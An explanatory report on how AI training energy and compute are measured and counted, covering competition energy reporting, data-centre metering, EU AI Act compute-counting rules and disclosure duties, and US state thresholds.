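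In the tests, a line through one low-energy and one high-energy network came close to the ideal for the T4 and A40 chips. For the T4 and RTX 2080 Ti, it was an improvement but still not a good fit. Even so, two networks from the extremes worked better for that pair than a line fitted to all 34 networks available for fitting. The two networks had to be chosen carefully, because predictions based on a few picked at random could be worse than guessing the average. A curve fitted better than a straight line for every pair except the T4 and A40, so no single formula suited all the hardware.

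Adding the number of FLOP improved the fit for all pairs of chips. Adding only the number of parameters generally made it worse, though adding both gave the best fit for most pairs. But a formula with FLOP needs at least three reference models, and one with both FLOP and parameters needs at least four.

The test covered only small networks on four fairly old chips and left out the processor and memory, which used about half of the average DCASE system's training energy in 2024. Still, DCASE uses only one reference model, and its adjustment is probably least reliable for systems much larger or smaller than the baseline. A second reference run with a larger model would improve this, and ten epochs take little energy.

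### Overstating the baseline

A team can also cheat by overstating its baseline energy, because the formula divides by that value and a higher baseline lowers the adjusted figure. For example, a team whose machine is identical to the organisers' might use 0.029 kWh for the reference run. Reporting 0.058 kWh instead would halve its adjusted energy, even if it reported its own system's energy correctly.

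The organisers excluded plainly incorrect reports, but they would have trouble noticing a moderate exaggeration. In 2024 the average team reported 0.052 kWh, with a standard deviation of 0.023, so a report of 0.058 kWh would look ordinary. The organisers could compare the baseline figures of teams with the same GPU, though differences in processor and memory would leave the comparison open to some dispute.

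A team can also overstate its baseline by accident. CodeCarbon counts the whole machine's energy by default, so another user's program running during the reference run will raise the result. This could also happen during the main training run, but the reference run is so short that one hour of other activity can distort it much more. Repeating the reference run a few times and reporting every result would help with accidents but do little to stop a team that wanted to deceive.

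DCASE teams would have gained very little from this kind of cheating, but if energy counted towards the ranking, the organisers would need to run the baseline themselves or have someone watch the run.

### From one machine to a cluster

Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips in a data centre, and CodeCarbon leaves out much of the equipment those chips need. Like MLPerf entrants, developers would probably rely on their servers' sensors, along with the building's electricity meters.

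How much the choice of meter matters is clear from measurements at a research data centre in Trieste with about 70 servers. Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato (2026), in *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures*, recorded power at every level from the chip to the building while a server with eight H100 GPUs ran language models. For the largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, running on all eight GPUs, they found the following energy per 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) the model generated:

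| What the figure includes | Energy (watt-hours) |
|---|---|
| GPUs only | 0.75 |
| GPUs and processors | 0.89 |
| Whole server, with fans, memory, drives and internal network | 1.29 |
| Whole server plus its share of cooling and power losses | 1.77 |

The GPUs account for well under half of the total, so a figure based on GPU readings alone would have been too low by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6 across all the tests. The highest factors come from tests in which most of the server's GPUs were idle. With all eight busy, as they normally would be in training, the factor was about 2.5.

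CodeCarbon covers roughly the first two rows, plus a small assumed amount for memory. On this server it would probably report about 30% less energy than the whole server used, and about half of what the building used. The 30% gap is close to what Fischer found on a single workstation. These figures come from running models rather than training them, and training might divide the energy somewhat differently. But two developers could still report energy figures that differ by a factor of two for the same training run if one counted only the processors and the other included the building.

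Cooling energy is hard to account for because it varies and because part of the cooling happens inside the server. At the Trieste centre, the PUE ranged from 1.25 to 1.60 with the outdoor temperature. The same job could therefore use about a quarter more energy on a hot day, so an annual average may be wrong for a run that lasts a few weeks. Tschand and colleagues point out that an air-cooled server's power reading includes its fans, while a liquid-cooled server's reading leaves out the pumps that do the same work elsewhere in the building. Comparing server readings therefore makes the liquid-cooled machine look more efficient than it is.

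The energy used by shared equipment has to be divided among the jobs that use it, which requires choosing a rule. The Trieste centre's 23 storage servers drew about 9.2 kilowatts when idle and only 5% more under heavy use, so almost all of their energy goes into keeping the storage available. Network switches also draw power continuously. If a developer devotes a whole cluster to one training run, all of this shared energy counts toward that run. But if the cluster also runs experiments or serves customers, the developer can choose a rule that makes the training run's energy use look small.

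GPUs also use energy when they are doing almost no computation. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) tracked 756 GPUs in a university cluster for 31 days and identified periods in which a program was loaded but the GPU did almost nothing for at least five seconds, often because it was waiting for data. In training jobs, these periods took up 13% of the running time and 6% of the energy. One GPU model drew about 110 watts in this state, against 35 watts with no program loaded. A power meter on the GPU records this energy even though the GPU does hardly any arithmetic. GPUs with no job assigned, or with a job that had not yet loaded its program, used about another 7% of the cluster's electricity, which an energy report that begins when the program starts would leave out.

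A company can include idle machines in its energy figures. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) counts the energy used by AI chips, the servers around them, idle machines and data-centre overhead. It covers the use of Google's Gemini assistant, not training, but it shows that a large developer can collect figures at all these levels in a working system.

Hardware failures also complicate the energy figures. In a large run, thousands of chips work in step, and the failure of one can stop them all. The developer then replaces the machine and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. If the run fails 40 minutes after the last save, the cluster has to repeat 40 minutes of work. The building's meter records the energy used by both attempts, the wait between them, and any spare machines kept switched on. A calculation based on the finished model's training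 steps would count the repeated work only once.

Without power readings, researchers usually estimate energy use by multiplying the hardware's rated power by the running time. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with measurements from servers containing eight H100s. The manufacturer rates such a server at 10.2 kilowatts, but even demanding training jobs drew no more than 76% of that on average, or about 7.8 kilowatts. Estimates from rated power were off by 27–37%, while a model that used the number of floating-point operations was off by about 11%. The rated-power method therefore tends to overstate the servers' energy use, unlike CodeCarbon, which understates it.

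The building's electricity meter avoids most of these estimates, and its readings are harder to dispute because the power company bills for the same electricity. But it records all the electricity used in the building. At a site used only to train one model, the reading is close to the energy of the run, including energy used during failures and waiting. At a site with many uses, someone has to combine the reading with the servers' own readings and with records of which job ran where, both of which the developer holds.

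## How to count the compute used to train a model

An electricity meter can measure the energy used in a training run, but a developer usually has to calculate the training compute. The calculation needs only a few inputs. Deciding which computation counts as training is harder, and for a model near a legal threshold, that decision can matter more than any error in the arithmetic.

### Two formulas

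For developers who offer models in the EU, the instructions are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers may choose their own method, and the annex describes two common ones. The hardware-based approach starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

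One of the Commission's examples is a language model that trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At a utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The hours are from the model's public documentation, but the 50% is an assumption. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for language model training. Over that range, the same hours give 2.6 to 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so an outsider who knows the chips and the hours but not the utilisation can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

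A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The Commission wants developers to count every operation equally, whatever the precision, so the peak speed in the formula has to match the format used in the run. A developer who entered the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run, and left the utilisation unchanged, would double the result.

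The architecture-based approach starts from the model and its data. For most large language models, the Commission gives a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. A token counts each time the model trains on it. Another model in the annex trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so the Commission enters 10 trillion tokens.

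This formula is for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. Erben and colleagues advise counting only the active parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, counting all of them would make the estimate ten times too high. If a developer freezes part of a model while training the rest, each frozen parameter requires about four operations per token instead of six.

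The formula also leaves out the compute used to relate each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission limits the formula to models whose number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens they can take in at once. Practically every language model meets this condition, since one twelfth of even a million tokens is only about 83,000. Erben and colleagues more usefully warn that developers who train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens need a more detailed formula.

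### Both formulas applied to Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 with enough information to try both methods. It reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also reported 30.8 million hours on H100 chips, which is 78 days of continuous work for the 16,384 chips it used. It gave a utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the set-up. With 40%, the hardware formula gives a higher figure:

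30.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Nearly half of this 16% gap comes from the long passages that the simple formula leaves out. Most of the training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% used passages of 131,000. When Erben and colleagues included the long passages, the architecture-based estimate rose to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

The rest of the gap is probably due to utilisation. The two methods would agree if the chips had averaged 37% utilisation over all 30.8 million hours, instead of 40%. Hardware failures are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures lowered utilisation in the Llama 3 run by only about 1%. The reported hours may include some fine-tuning or other work besides the main run, or the chips may have been slower on average than in the set-ups Meta measured.

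The gap is larger for other models. For 23 models with enough public information, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). For Llama this gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, very close to the detailed calculation.

The two methods aren't fully independent, though. Developers usually work out utilisation from the number of tokens the system processes per second and the number of operations each token needs. They calculate the operations per token from the model's architecture, so a mistake about the architecture can carry over into the hardware-based estimate.

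### How much error the Commission allows

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported value. A developer that reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP therefore judges that the true figure is between about 2.7 × 10^25 and 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Either of the two Llama estimates would meet this standard.

The margin is wide partly because the Commission expects a first estimate before the main run starts, when the developer can only predict utilisation and the length of the run. The margin makes little difference for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which is far above the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP for additional safety duties. But the developer of a smaller model could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP and be within the margin even if the true figure were 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

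The developer can't simply pick the low end of the range, because the estimate has to reflect its best judgement. The developer must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainty, but this documentation could look much the same whether it estimated honestly or favoured the low end.

### What the Commission includes and leaves out

The EU threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. According to the introduction to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, this includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first training run on a very large amount of data. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows, for instance to make the model better at conversation. The Commission turned this into a general rule that developers should count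 all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

Any computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters counts. So does the computation used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are public. Developers also have to count the compute for samples they discard. If a model generates 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. When a developer merges several models into one, or starts from the parameters of an existing model, the compute used to produce the earlier parameters counts too.

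The Commission also lists computation that developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that are publicly available
- evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments that help only through what people learn from them
- training the parent model in distillation, where a model learns from the outputs of another, often larger one
- training helper models, such as the reward model that scores a model's answers during fine-tuning
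- repeating calculations to save memory

During training, a chip has to store many intermediate results for the backward pass. To save memory, developers often delete some of them and calculate them again later. In the extreme case, this repeats the whole forward pass and raises the work from six operations per parameter and token to eight. A developer that counted every operation when measuring utilisation could therefore overstate the compute by up to a third. To avoid this, it would need to count only the useful operations.

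The exclusion for distillation seems the most questionable to me, at least if the aim is to find capable models. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large parent model, then 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on the parent's answers. The small model's total includes the compute used to generate the private training data with the parent, but not the compute used to train the parent, even though much of the small model's ability may come from it. If the parent's training did count, however, the developer would have to add that compute to the total for every small model trained on the parent's answers, and many of those models could be too weak to need regulating as frontier systems.

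The exclusion for experiments assumes that humans learn from them. If AI agents ran the experiments and chose the next training method, it would be unclear whether the exclusion still applied.

For smaller models, the count includes fewer kinds of compute. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts toward that threshold. A developer may therefore need two totals for the same model, one for each threshold.

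The Commission does not seem to have revised these rules in 2026. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the July 2025 version at the beginning of May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's newsletter from the end of July, dates the guidelines to both 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026. These dates are probably mistakes, because the newsletter describes the same criterion of 10^23 FLOP and the original appeared on 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with authority, but the Commission plans to base its enforcement on them. It has also said that the list of exclusions may change as technology develops.

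### Counting by default

Erben and colleagues proposed a different way to draw the line. They worried that a list of techniques would soon be out of date, so they wanted a rule that could deal with methods nobody had invented yet. Their proposal is to count computation by default if it directly contributes to the parameters of the final model. For unclear cases they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
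2. Does it create inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the compute counts. Operations that together make up less than 20% of the total would need no detailed tracking, unless the regulator asks about them.

Despite its name, this rule can produce a lower total than the Commission's. Erben and colleagues would leave out ordinary synthetic data because a developer can store it and use it again to train other models. They compare generating it to preparing any other dataset, and think it would be unfair to treat a company that generates its own synthetic data differently from one that buys it. The compute can also be hard to calculate. One public dataset contains answers from 17 models, many from companies that have not disclosed their compute, and a developer that privately built a similar dataset would struggle to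 work out the total. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act itself lists synthetic data generation, and the Commission followed the law on this point.

The two approaches also differ on combined models. Suppose a developer takes ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's rule on existing parameters points to a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest model, here 10^25 FLOP, because combining models tends to bring together abilities the models already have. They admit that a developer could use this method to hide compute by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence of it.

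In other cases, Erben and colleagues' rule is stricter than the Commission's. Some methods train two models against each other, and each depends on the other's progress. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both, while the Commission lets developers leave out the training of helper models.

These choices affect which formula is practical. The hardware-based method counts everything the chips do, so it can't easily separate training steps from evaluations run on the same machines. The architecture-based method can produce a separate total for each activity, but only if the developer knows how many tokens each one processed. Each exception to a rule makes it depend more on these internal records, which is one reason Erben and colleagues advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques.

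### One model, several totals

An invented example shows how much the rules matter. A developer pre-trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Some of these tokens come from the developer's older model, which has 400 billion parameters. The older model wrote 2.5 trillion tokens, and the developer kept a tenth of them. The new model then goes through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Writing text takes only two operations per parameter per token, because there is no backward pass.

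| Activity | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 12 trillion tokens | 7.2 | counts | counts |
| Parameter updates in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 0.5 trillion tokens | 0.3 | counts | counts |
| Attempts written during reinforcement learning, 5 trillion tokens | 1.0 | counts | counts |
| Private training text from the older model, 2.5 trillion tokens | 2.0 | counts | left out |
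| Failed experiments | 3.0 | left out | left out |
| Training a reward model | 0.2 | left out | left out |
| Evaluations | 0.1 | left out | left out |
| Training the older model | 30.0 | left out | left out |
| **Total** | **43.8** | **10.5** | **8.5** |

The model's training compute is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rules, just above the EU threshold, and 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP under the experts' rule, which is below it. If the developer published the text from its older model, the Commission's total would also fall to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, although the model would be the same. If the Commission's total left out only the compute used for the discarded text, it would fall to 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

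Counting the experiments would raise the Commission's total to 1.35 × 10^25. Counting everything, including the training of the older model, gives more than four times the Commission's figure. The parameter updates alone come to 7.5 × 10^24. The highest total is almost six times the lowest, whereas the two formulas for Llama differ by 16%. A compute figure is therefore of limited use without a list of what it includes, even if the developer calculated it carefully.

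### The trials behind the final run

The example's 3 × 10^24 FLOP for failed experiments is modest compared with some real projects. In 2022, an international group of researchers trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat estimated that the final run used about 433,000 kWh, only 37% of the electricity for all the project's computing. The rest included electricity for training smaller models and running evaluations.

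The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, published a similar account of its own language models in 2025. It found that development had about half the environmental impact of the final training runs, or about a third of the total. Both projects measured energy or emissions, and the shares of FLOP may differ somewhat because small experiments often use chips less efficiently than a long run. The projects also divided their work differently, but both show that a figure for the final run can leave out a third or more of the computing.

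Whether to include experiments depends on what the figure is for. An estimate of a model's environmental impact should include them, since they used electricity whether or not they succeeded. The case for leaving them out is stronger when the figure is used to judge a model's capability. Erben and colleagues argue that failed experiments add to general knowledge, much as earlier published research does, and that it makes little sense to assign them to one model. One experiment may also benefit five later models, and counting it five times would exaggerate the total.

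Counting only the final training run leaves out the compute used to develop the training recipe. Two models can therefore have the same count even if one developer used ten times as much compute to find a better recipe, which may well make its model more capable.

Competitions similarly count only the systems that teams submit, mostly because organisers don't see the rest. If a DCASE team trained 30 versions of its system and entered four, its energy report did not include the other 26. This is reasonable for a small research competition, since an organiser would have trouble defining a trial and could not check how many a team had run.

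Competitions and the Commission differ more on whether to count training that someone else did. A DCASE team that built on an audio model from the internet would normally measure only the energy of its own training, not the energy used to train the audio model. The Commission wants a developer that starts from existing parameters to add the compute used to produce them. Otherwise a developer could take a very large open model, train it a little more and report very little compute.

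Most of these questions don't arise in MLPerf because every entrant trains the same model to the same level of quality. Frontier developers choose their own data, methods and number of training stages, so the regulator has to define which compute counts.

### Where training has no clear end

Deciding which compute to count was easier when almost all of it went into one pre-training run. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues roughly estimated that one type of fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so an error in that figure hardly affects the total. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, they cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute went into the later stages. They say they probably would not have predicted such a shift a year earlier.

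Much of this change comes from reinforcement learning, where a model does a lot of computation that looks like ordinary use. It writes long attempts at a problem, and the developer may train it on only some of them. Suppose a model writes ten tokens for every token it is trained on. Writing those ten tokens takes 20 operations per parameter, and training on the one takes six. A developer that applied the simple formula only to the training tokens would report six of these 26 operations, less than a quarter.

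AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind trained in 2017 to play the board game Go, is a more extreme case. It learned by playing against itself, and before each move it searched through many possible continuations. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the training on that move about 10^11, so more than 99% of the computation went into producing the training examples. They would clearly count the search, because the examples depended on the current state of the model and would have been much less useful for training another one. The Commission's general rule would also count it.

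This can be difficult to measure in practice. A developer may generate text and update the parameters on the same chips at the same time, using different number formats. Current tools report how busy a chip is, but not how much of that activity comes from each program. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the lowest-precision format for everything on the chip, which is likely to overstate the total. They think such sharing is rare in frontier training because it makes memory hard to manage.

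Developers also keep training models after release. The Commission therefore treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run onwards, including all later work by the same developer, so the count keeps growing. A model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP at release would pass the threshold after three small updates of 4 × 10^23 FLOP each. For this reason, developers below the threshold are supposed to monitor their totals throughout the model's life.

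Counting the compute from every update toward a model's total prevents a developer from dividing one long training process into several small models. But the figure then needs a date, because the model that people use in December may have had more training than the one with the same name in June. The total may also become a weaker indicator of capability as it grows, if many of the updates only refresh the model's knowledge or correct its tone.

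A reasoning model can improve its answers by working on a question for longer, or by writing several answers and choosing the best. This computation does not change the model's parameters, so it is not training compute, but two users of the same model may get quite different levels of capability depending on how much of it they pay for. Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of a threshold for developers, since it happens after training and often under someone else's control. They would count it, however, if a developer used the same techniques to produce training examples.

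Whether an operation counts toward training compute can thus depend on what happens to its output. If a company's model writes an answer for a customer and the company later selects that answer for training, the answer becomes private synthetic data. Read literally, the Commission's rule would then include the compute used to write it, and perhaps also the compute used to write the answers that the company considered and rejected. The annex has no example of this kind. A developer with many millions of users could reach very different totals depending on how it reads the rule.

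## What frontier developers must disclose and what they publish

EU law requires developers to record the compute and energy used to train a general-purpose model, but they give these figures only to regulators, usually on request. California and New York have AI safety laws that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, but neither state requires developers to report how much they used. The public relies mostly on what companies choose to publish.

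### The documentation duty in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. According to the text of Annex XI on SpringLex, this documentation includes the computing resources used for training (for example the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, the level of detail should suit the model's size and risk. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law as of late July, still includes the documentation duty.

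The Act doesn't prescribe a format for these figures, but a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 does. The Commission and a board of national representatives accepted the Code in August 2025 as an adequate way to show compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Code's *Model Documentation Form* shows which of three groups may see each item: the AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI, and "downstream" companies that build the model into their own products.

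| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | order of magnitude only | nothing |
| Energy used for training | megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | the same | nothing |
| Training time | days, and chip-days for each type of chip | a range, such as 1–3 months | nothing |
| Number of parameters | two significant figures | a range, such as 100–500 billion | the same range |
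| Amount of training data | two significant figures | one significant figure | nothing |
| Compute for a sample task after training | two significant figures | the same | nothing |

When compute is reported only to the order of magnitude, models trained with 1.1 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP both appear as 10^25, although the second used about eight times as much. However, national authorities may see the energy figure in full. An authority that also knew which chips the developer used could probably use it to get a more precise estimate of compute than the rounded figure.

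The AI Office can see much more, including the number of parameters, the amount of data and the chip-days. That is nearly everything it needs for both of the Commission's formulas, although the form has no separate field for utilisation. The developer must also describe how it measured or estimated its compute and energy. The two significant figures suggest more precision than the Commission expects, since its guidelines allow an error of 30%.

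The form has no field for emissions or for where training took place, so a regulator could not calculate the carbon footprint from it. It also doesn't define which energy use counts as "training", and that choice alone can change the energy figure by a factor of two.

### Who can ask for the figures

A developer that follows the Code must have the information ready when it puts the model on the EU market. It sends the compute and energy figures only when the AI Office requests them. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only what is strictly necessary for the regulator's work at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Under Article 78 of the Act, everyone who receives the information must protect trade secrets and keep the data secure.

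This routine is weaker than the one in the DCASE competition, where every team submitted its energy file with its results, so the organisers could see at once which files were missing or unusable. The AI Office may not discover a blank or careless entry until it asks for it, perhaps years after the training run.

The AI Office can ask for old versions of a model's documentation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the Code's rules on documentation, developers must update the documentation when the model changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release on the market. A model's total compute grows with later training, so the AI Office could use these versions to check what the developer had recorded at each stage. The Code also encourages developers to consider publishing some or all of the documentation, but doesn't require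 it.

Free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In 2025, Meta declined to sign the Code and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so neither company has committed to the form. Both must still meet Article 53 but can organise their documentation differently.

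The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

Developers do have to publish one document about training, a summary of their training data. In the Commission's template, they report the amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the middle range corresponds to anywhere from 6 × 10^20 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Most frontier models probably belong in the top range, which has no upper limit.

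### Notification above 10^25 FLOP

Developers of the largest models must contact the Commission without waiting for a request. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets this condition or when the developer knows that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the two weeks can start before training begins.

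The notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition, normally the compute estimate. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, without revealing trade secrets. Outsiders can infer little about a model's compute from its inclusion on the list, because the Commission can designate models for other reasons, such as their capabilities or number of users.

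A developer that estimates that it trained its model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify anyone. If the estimate is too low, the Commission receives no figure to question, and would have to notice the model some other way and then request the documentation.

### The first requests and the fines

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them from the perspective of developers, whom Mätzler's firm represents before the EU authorities. Mätzler found the AI Office very cooperative before August. The requests showed that it now expected developers to have drafted their documentation, appointed an EU representative if necessary, and checked whether their models counted as general-purpose or posed systemic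 risk. The AI Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their safety duties.

A developer must estimate its training compute to check the criteria for systemic risk. It therefore needed that figure to prepare for the requests, whether or not they covered compute directly. It had no such need for an energy estimate, because no duty depends on how much energy a model used.

The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so an employee who knew that a compute figure was wrong could report it to the office.

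The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. As quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the article covers developers that fail to answer a request or that supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

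To fine a developer, the Commission has to show that it acted intentionally or negligently, so carelessness with a compute figure can be enough. In DCASE, the worst that happened to a careless team was that the organisers left its system out of their energy analysis. But an estimate that is within the 30% margin and comes with a reasonable method would be hard to call incorrect.

### When a developer leaves the energy field blank

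The documentation form lets a developer enter "N/A" for energy if it can't make an estimate because a cloud company or chip supplier withholds critical information. The developer then has to name the kind of information it lacks. Annex XI has no such exception.

In October 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained about this difference to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. He argued that the exception violates the text of the Act and makes the transparency duty impossible to enforce, according to *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

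Lagodinsky had first asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. Lagodinsky also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, which would make it generally valid across the EU.

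The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. She asked the Commission to respond to the concerns about energy reporting, explain why it believed it couldn't assess individual parts of the Code, and say how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act.

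The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 8 October 2026. Her announcement, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), encouraged the Commission to do what the Act intends on energy data. She can't force an EU institution to change a rule, so the exception stays in the Code unless the Commission and the Code's other participants revise it.

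Lagodinsky's reading fits the Act better than the exception does. Annex XI already covers developers that don't know their energy consumption by having them estimate it from the computing resources. A developer that rents chips nearly always knows the chip-hours, since it pays for them. Training Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s. A server with eight of these chips has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so training at full rated power would use about 39 million kWh. At 76% of rated power, the highest average that Newkirk and colleagues measured, the total would be about 30 million kWh.

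That estimate leaves out cooling, and the developer may not know how efficiently the cloud company cools its building. The developer could still add a typical overhead and disclose that it did. The form also mentions estimating energy from computing resources, so few developers should qualify for the exception if the AI Office applies it strictly. The weakness is that the developer decides first whether missing information is "critical", and the AI Office sees the reason only if it requests the form.

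### No common method yet

Article 53 also lets the Commission set methods for measuring and calculating these figures in a delegated act, a binding rule that fills in the details of a law. Without one, developers are asked to describe their own methods on the form.

In spring 2026 the Commission was still collecting information for such a method. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) gives 15 May as the closing date of a consultation for AI developers. The answers feed into a Commission-funded study meant to produce a framework for measuring AI energy use and perhaps an energy label. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the consultation covered both training and later use, and asked developers and their suppliers how accessible the necessary data were. Access matters for the "N/A" exception because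 developers would have little reason to leave the field blank if cloud companies routinely had to give customers their energy data.

DCASE and MLPerf chose their methods before participants started, so readers could at least tell what each figure was supposed to include. The EU required figures before choosing a method, so the first energy data it collects will probably mix several methods.

### Thresholds without figures in the United States

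The US government also required companies to report for about fifteen months, under an order President Biden issued in October 2023. Companies that trained or planned to train models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training activities, security measures and safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

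The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. Their owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power. About 100,000 H100 chips reach this limit at their peak 16-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the two thresholds covered roughly the same companies. A regulator that knew the size of every cluster could also estimate how large a training run each company could carry out.

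In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made companies report every quarter. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the rule became final.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but they don't have to report its training compute. They must also report serious safety incidents to a state agency, and the state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation.

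New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, has the same compute threshold and, after amendments, largely the same approach. It doesn't require developers to disclose the compute figure either. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million.

| Rule | Role of training compute | Who receives a compute figure |
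|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | around 10^23 FLOP suggests a general-purpose model | AI Office on request; national authorities see it rounded |
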